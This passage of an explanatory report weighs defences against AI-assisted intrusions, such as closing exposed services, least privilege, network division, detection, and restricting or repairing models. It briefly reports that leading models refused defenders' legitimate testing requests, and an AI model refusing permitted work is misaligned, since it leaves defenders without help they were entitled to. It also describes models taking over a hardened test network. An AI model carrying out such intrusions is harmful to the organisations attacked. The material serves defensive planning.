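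Other intruders log in with credentials they have found or stolen. Removing stray credentials, such as the password on the test server, takes away their easiest route. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password useless by itself, although attackers can still trick staff into approving a login, as the Russian-linked spies did. Passkeys are better because they are stored on a person's device and work only with the genuine site, so the bookkeeper could not have emailed one to an impostor. These measures help less against a model that doesn't need a password, and the Astra models started Zero Energy without one.

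*Least privilege* means giving each account only the access its job requires. Together with dividing the network, it blocks an intruder's path from a foothold to their goal. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, gives everyday examples in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). Every machine should have its own administrator password, and most office computers never need to connect directly to one another. These barriers work the same way whether the intruder got in through a zero-day or by deceiving an employee.

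Detection can stop an attack chain partway if somebody acts on the alarm. Tested recovery comes last and limits long-term damage. A firm that can restore its files does not need to pay a criminal who has locked them, but a backup does not help against a threat to publish stolen files.

| Measure | Link it removes | Who has reason to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing exposed services | The intruder's first point of contact | All three views |
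| Faster patching | Known vulnerabilities in whatever stays exposed | Narrow and scale views; general hacking power only in part |
| Removing stray credentials | Logging in as a rightful user | Narrow and scale views; general hacking power only in part |
| Second-factor login | Logging in with a stolen password alone | Narrow and scale views; general hacking power only in part |
| Least privilege | The step from one account to everything else | All three views |
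| Dividing the network | The step from a foothold to the goal | All three views |
| Detection | The time an intruder needs for the later steps | All three views, above all general hacking power |
| Tested recovery | Lasting damage | All three views |

An organisation that can't decide which view is right can therefore start with the five measures that all three support. For the furniture firm, that means first switching off the test server and separating the accounts machine from everything else.

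### The NCSC's posts of November and December

The NCSC reached similar priorities from the incidents reported to it. According to Martin, the agency said in its post of 24 November that best practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. It insisted that AI had not made established precautions obsolete and that strong foundations had never mattered more.

This judgement deserves considerable weight because it comes from people who handle real incidents. But "best practice" covers many measures, and almost any break-in looks preventable once investigators know which setting allowed it. Preventing it might still have been expensive. The agency could also judge only the attacks it had seen, mostly noisy ones by people using cheap tools.

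A week later, after Zero Energy, the NCSC sounded more urgent and called on organisations to reassess their resilience. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned in a post on 1 December that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It was most worried about those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that the test was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

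The NCSC wants technical staff to start with systems that face the internet. They should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be there, move much of the rest behind a VPN or an identity check, and install fixes within hours. Next, they should deal with old systems. If they can't scan, update or monitor an exposed system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. They should then introduce passkeys, keep tested backups and rehearse for an incident across the rest of the network.

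Installing fixes within hours carries its own risk, because it leaves little time to test them. The NCSC's Dave Chismon gives the example of a fix that takes down the VPN. That is another reason to close services first, since an organisation with fewer exposed systems has fewer fixes to rush.

The November post describes what attackers did in the autumn, and the December post describes what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off. The two are consistent on the facts and recommend much the same things, and the NCSC itself says that the December advice is not new. But the November post is more reassuring, and someone who read only that one might underestimate the risk to an organisation with sound basics. AISI had followed many best practices in building Zero Energy, and two models still took over its research network. Best practice may have been enough against nearly everything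 the NCSC had seen and still not be enough against future attacks.

How soon that matters to ordinary firms depends on when criminals get comparable models. KBY Technologies cites AISI reporting that downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones. If that lag is counted from the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, downloadable models would catch up between March and May 2027. The NCSC is more cautious and says they will probably reach comparable ability at some point in 2027.

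NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* is a formal assessment of the threat up to 2028. It draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check all the evidence. In June, Horne had singled out old technology as a likely target over the same period. In *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the agency also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from Russia, China and other hostile states.

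If these forecasts are right, faster patching won't protect many of the likely victims, because the makers of old equipment have often stopped issuing fixes for it. The owners will have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet. Two years is not long to replace the control systems of a power station, so for many owners disconnecting is the only realistic choice.

### Prevention, or planning for an intruder inside

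NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that an intruder will get in. Hutchins argues for prevention and calls the monitoring team "the last line of defense", but much of the prevention he recommends happens inside the network, so the two disagree less than it seems. He also wants organisations to hold drills in which testers start with a staff computer or an employee's password and defenders practise keeping them away from anything valuable.

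The main dispute is over how far to rely on people who watch for alarms. Hutchins thinks that many organisations buy monitoring instead of fixing their networks, sometimes just to satisfy an insurer. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first breaking in to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. A defender has to notice the alarm and contain the intruder in that time, but in many organisations the staff who receive the alarm have to ask somebody else before they can act.

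Hutchins was writing in September, before Zero Energy, and some of his case is now out of date. From AISI's spring test of Mythos Preview, he estimated that each successful takeover of an undefended network cost $8,000 to $42,000, which he said would be enough for a criminal to hire several people. By December, a newer model was taking over a hardened network for a median of $168. He also saw little sign that attackers were adopting AI, but the rise that the NCSC later reported was just beginning. His main argument still holds, because a password that an intruder can't reach is safe no matter how fast the intruder works or how little the attack costs.

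Barriers inside a network are worth building partly because they give a security team time to respond to an alarm. Zero Energy is a good argument for combining them with detection. Its defences didn't stop the Astra models, but they slowed them enough that an alert team might have had time to step in. On the furniture firm's undivided network, an intruder might need only minutes, and even a good alarm would probably come too late.

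Hutchins recommends that organisations with nobody on duty at night respond automatically to the clearest warning signs. Ordinary security software can immediately disconnect the suspect machine and lock its user's account. The risk of a false alarm is acceptable because staff can easily reconnect a machine, but they can't undo a ransomware attack.

### Restricting models or repairing software

AI companies vet customers to try to keep their strongest models away from attackers. This helps only while attackers have nothing comparable. Soon after the launch of Mythos Preview, a guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that its cyber capabilities would probably spread and that containing one model would not contain them. The commentator also mentioned that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had already reported progress with its own vulnerability-finding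 system. By the autumn, a Chinese model that anyone could download was turning published fixes into attacks on Firefox.

Restrictions on models also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found leading models refusing their requests, because testing a system looks much like attacking it. OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted.

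Vetted access can also miss organisations that need it. IAPS noted in April that Project Glasswing seemed to leave out the major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and water plants. Anthropic has since given many more organisations access. But the owners of such equipment often can't install fixes for the flaws a model would find, so access solves only part of their problem.

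People who believe that AI models have general hacking power have the strongest reason to favour restriction. If nearly every system has a flaw that a strong model can find, keeping the model away from attackers may be the most effective barrier left. Those who hold the narrow view would rather fix the software, which also protects against models that no company controls. IAPS considers secure design the most effective measure in the long run, because a software maker that removes a flaw before release protects thousands of customers without their having to do anything.

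The two policies work best together, because a delay helps little unless somebody uses it to make repairs. Mozilla made good use of the months when only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, but the owner of a forgotten server gained nothing from that time. Where the two policies compete for public money, repair is the better use of it, because downloadable models have quickly followed the restricted ones.

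### Using AI for defence

Chismon argues that attackers gain more from AI, at least for now, starting from Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' are always political. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays the examples in Chismon's post. Defenders have to get money to replace an ageing server, persuade whoever runs a system to pause it for updates, and win approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. A better model helps an attacker at once, while a defender with the same model may still be waiting for approval to act.

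Martin reports that Chismon still suggests using AI for defence, starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC offers a framework for judging an action by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. Changing a hospital's firewall is risky by these criteria, but disconnecting one laptop is low-risk by most of them, which supports Hutchins's advice about automatic responses.

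AISI is more hopeful. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes three uses: hardening systems, finding and investigating threats, and automating the response. Hardening looks the most promising, because a model that searches its owner's systems for flaws gets much the same clear feedback as an attacker's model. IAPS adds that automated test attacks could reach organisations that have never been able to afford human testers. The search still has to be careful, since a clumsy test can also disrupt a live system.

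The British government's larger plan, the proposed Cyber Shield, would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might sometimes act without human intervention. The plan is urgent because the NCSC expects attackers to be able to automate whole intrusions soon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough. He told organisations not to wait for such systems and to keep improving their security "the traditional way".

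The evidence so far is mixed. Over the summer, software makers issued fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, which looks like an early gain for defence. Chismon's view fits the autumn better. Software makers avoid many of the obstacles he describes because they can change their own code, but their customers still have to install the fixes.

### Organisations that cannot patch

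In the survey of organisations with industrial equipment that IAPS cites, 48% blamed slow patching on a lack of staff or expertise and 47% on fear of downtime. Telling such organisations to install fixes within hours won't achieve much. They can still block other steps in an attack by taking the equipment off the internet, putting it on its own section of the network and letting only a few accounts reach it. The flaw remains, but far fewer people can exploit it. Protection then depends on the barrier in front of the equipment, so that is what they have to keep up to date.

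Lohn observes that small firms can't afford large security teams or the most talented defenders, but that software makers and contractors do part of the defending for them. The furniture firm could rent its ordering page and accounts system from a provider that installs the fixes. It could turn on automatic updates everywhere else and keep a backup that nobody can alter from the office network.

Relying on a provider concentrates the risk, since one break-in there can expose every customer, as a ShinyHunters case showed. It is probably still worthwhile for a firm that forgets about its own servers, as long as the firm shares only the data the provider needs.

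### Has "do the basics" already failed?

None of this advice is new, and critics can fairly ask why it should work now. NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* announced Horne's first major speech as head of the agency, in late 2024, in which he warned of a widening gap between the risks and the country's ability to handle them, and urged organisations to follow the NCSC's advice. A year later, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) pointed out that "highly significant" incidents had risen by 50% in a year and questioned whether Britain's strategy was working fast enough. In November 2026, Horne was still complaining about vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

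The advice may also make people complacent. A board told that attackers use only familiar weaknesses may decide that AI has changed nothing and leave its budget unchanged. In *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, Kelly (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations and that MPs in a survey thought the country was unprepared. Zero Energy is another reason for concern, because its builders had gone well beyond the basics.

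The usual reply is that the advice has not failed, because most organisations never followed it. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses and says many organisations still fall short of the Cyber Assessment Framework. There is decent evidence that precautions work where they exist. Standard protections stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy. The NCSC's "nearly everything" statement supports the same conclusion for real attacks, though comparing break-in rates between organisations that do and don't take the precautions would be a better test.

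That reply is only half convincing. If organisations have ignored sound advice for decades, repeating it is a poor plan. Flake's maxim suggests that the obstacles are budgets and approvals, which another reminder doesn't remove. Precautions have worked better when they were automatic. Exploit kits, for instance, declined without anyone having to persuade millions of users to be careful. That is a reason to give software makers more responsibility, through safer default settings and liability for insecure products. IAPS also proposes that the US government buy software only from companies that meet standards for secure development.

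Incentives may change as well. If cheap agents now try to break into every exposed machine, more owners who neglect security will suffer break-ins, and some owners will learn from break-ins at other organisations. So far, though, there is much clearer evidence that attackers have changed their behaviour than that boards have.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the NCSC's wording makes boards complacent. An organisation can guard against complacency by measuring how well it does the basics. KBY Technologies suggests listing every service reachable from the internet, naming an owner for each, and marking those that staff can't patch within a day. It also expects boards to start asking how long their exposed systems go unpatched. The furniture firm had probably heard many times that it should update its software, but nobody had ever asked who was responsible for the test server.
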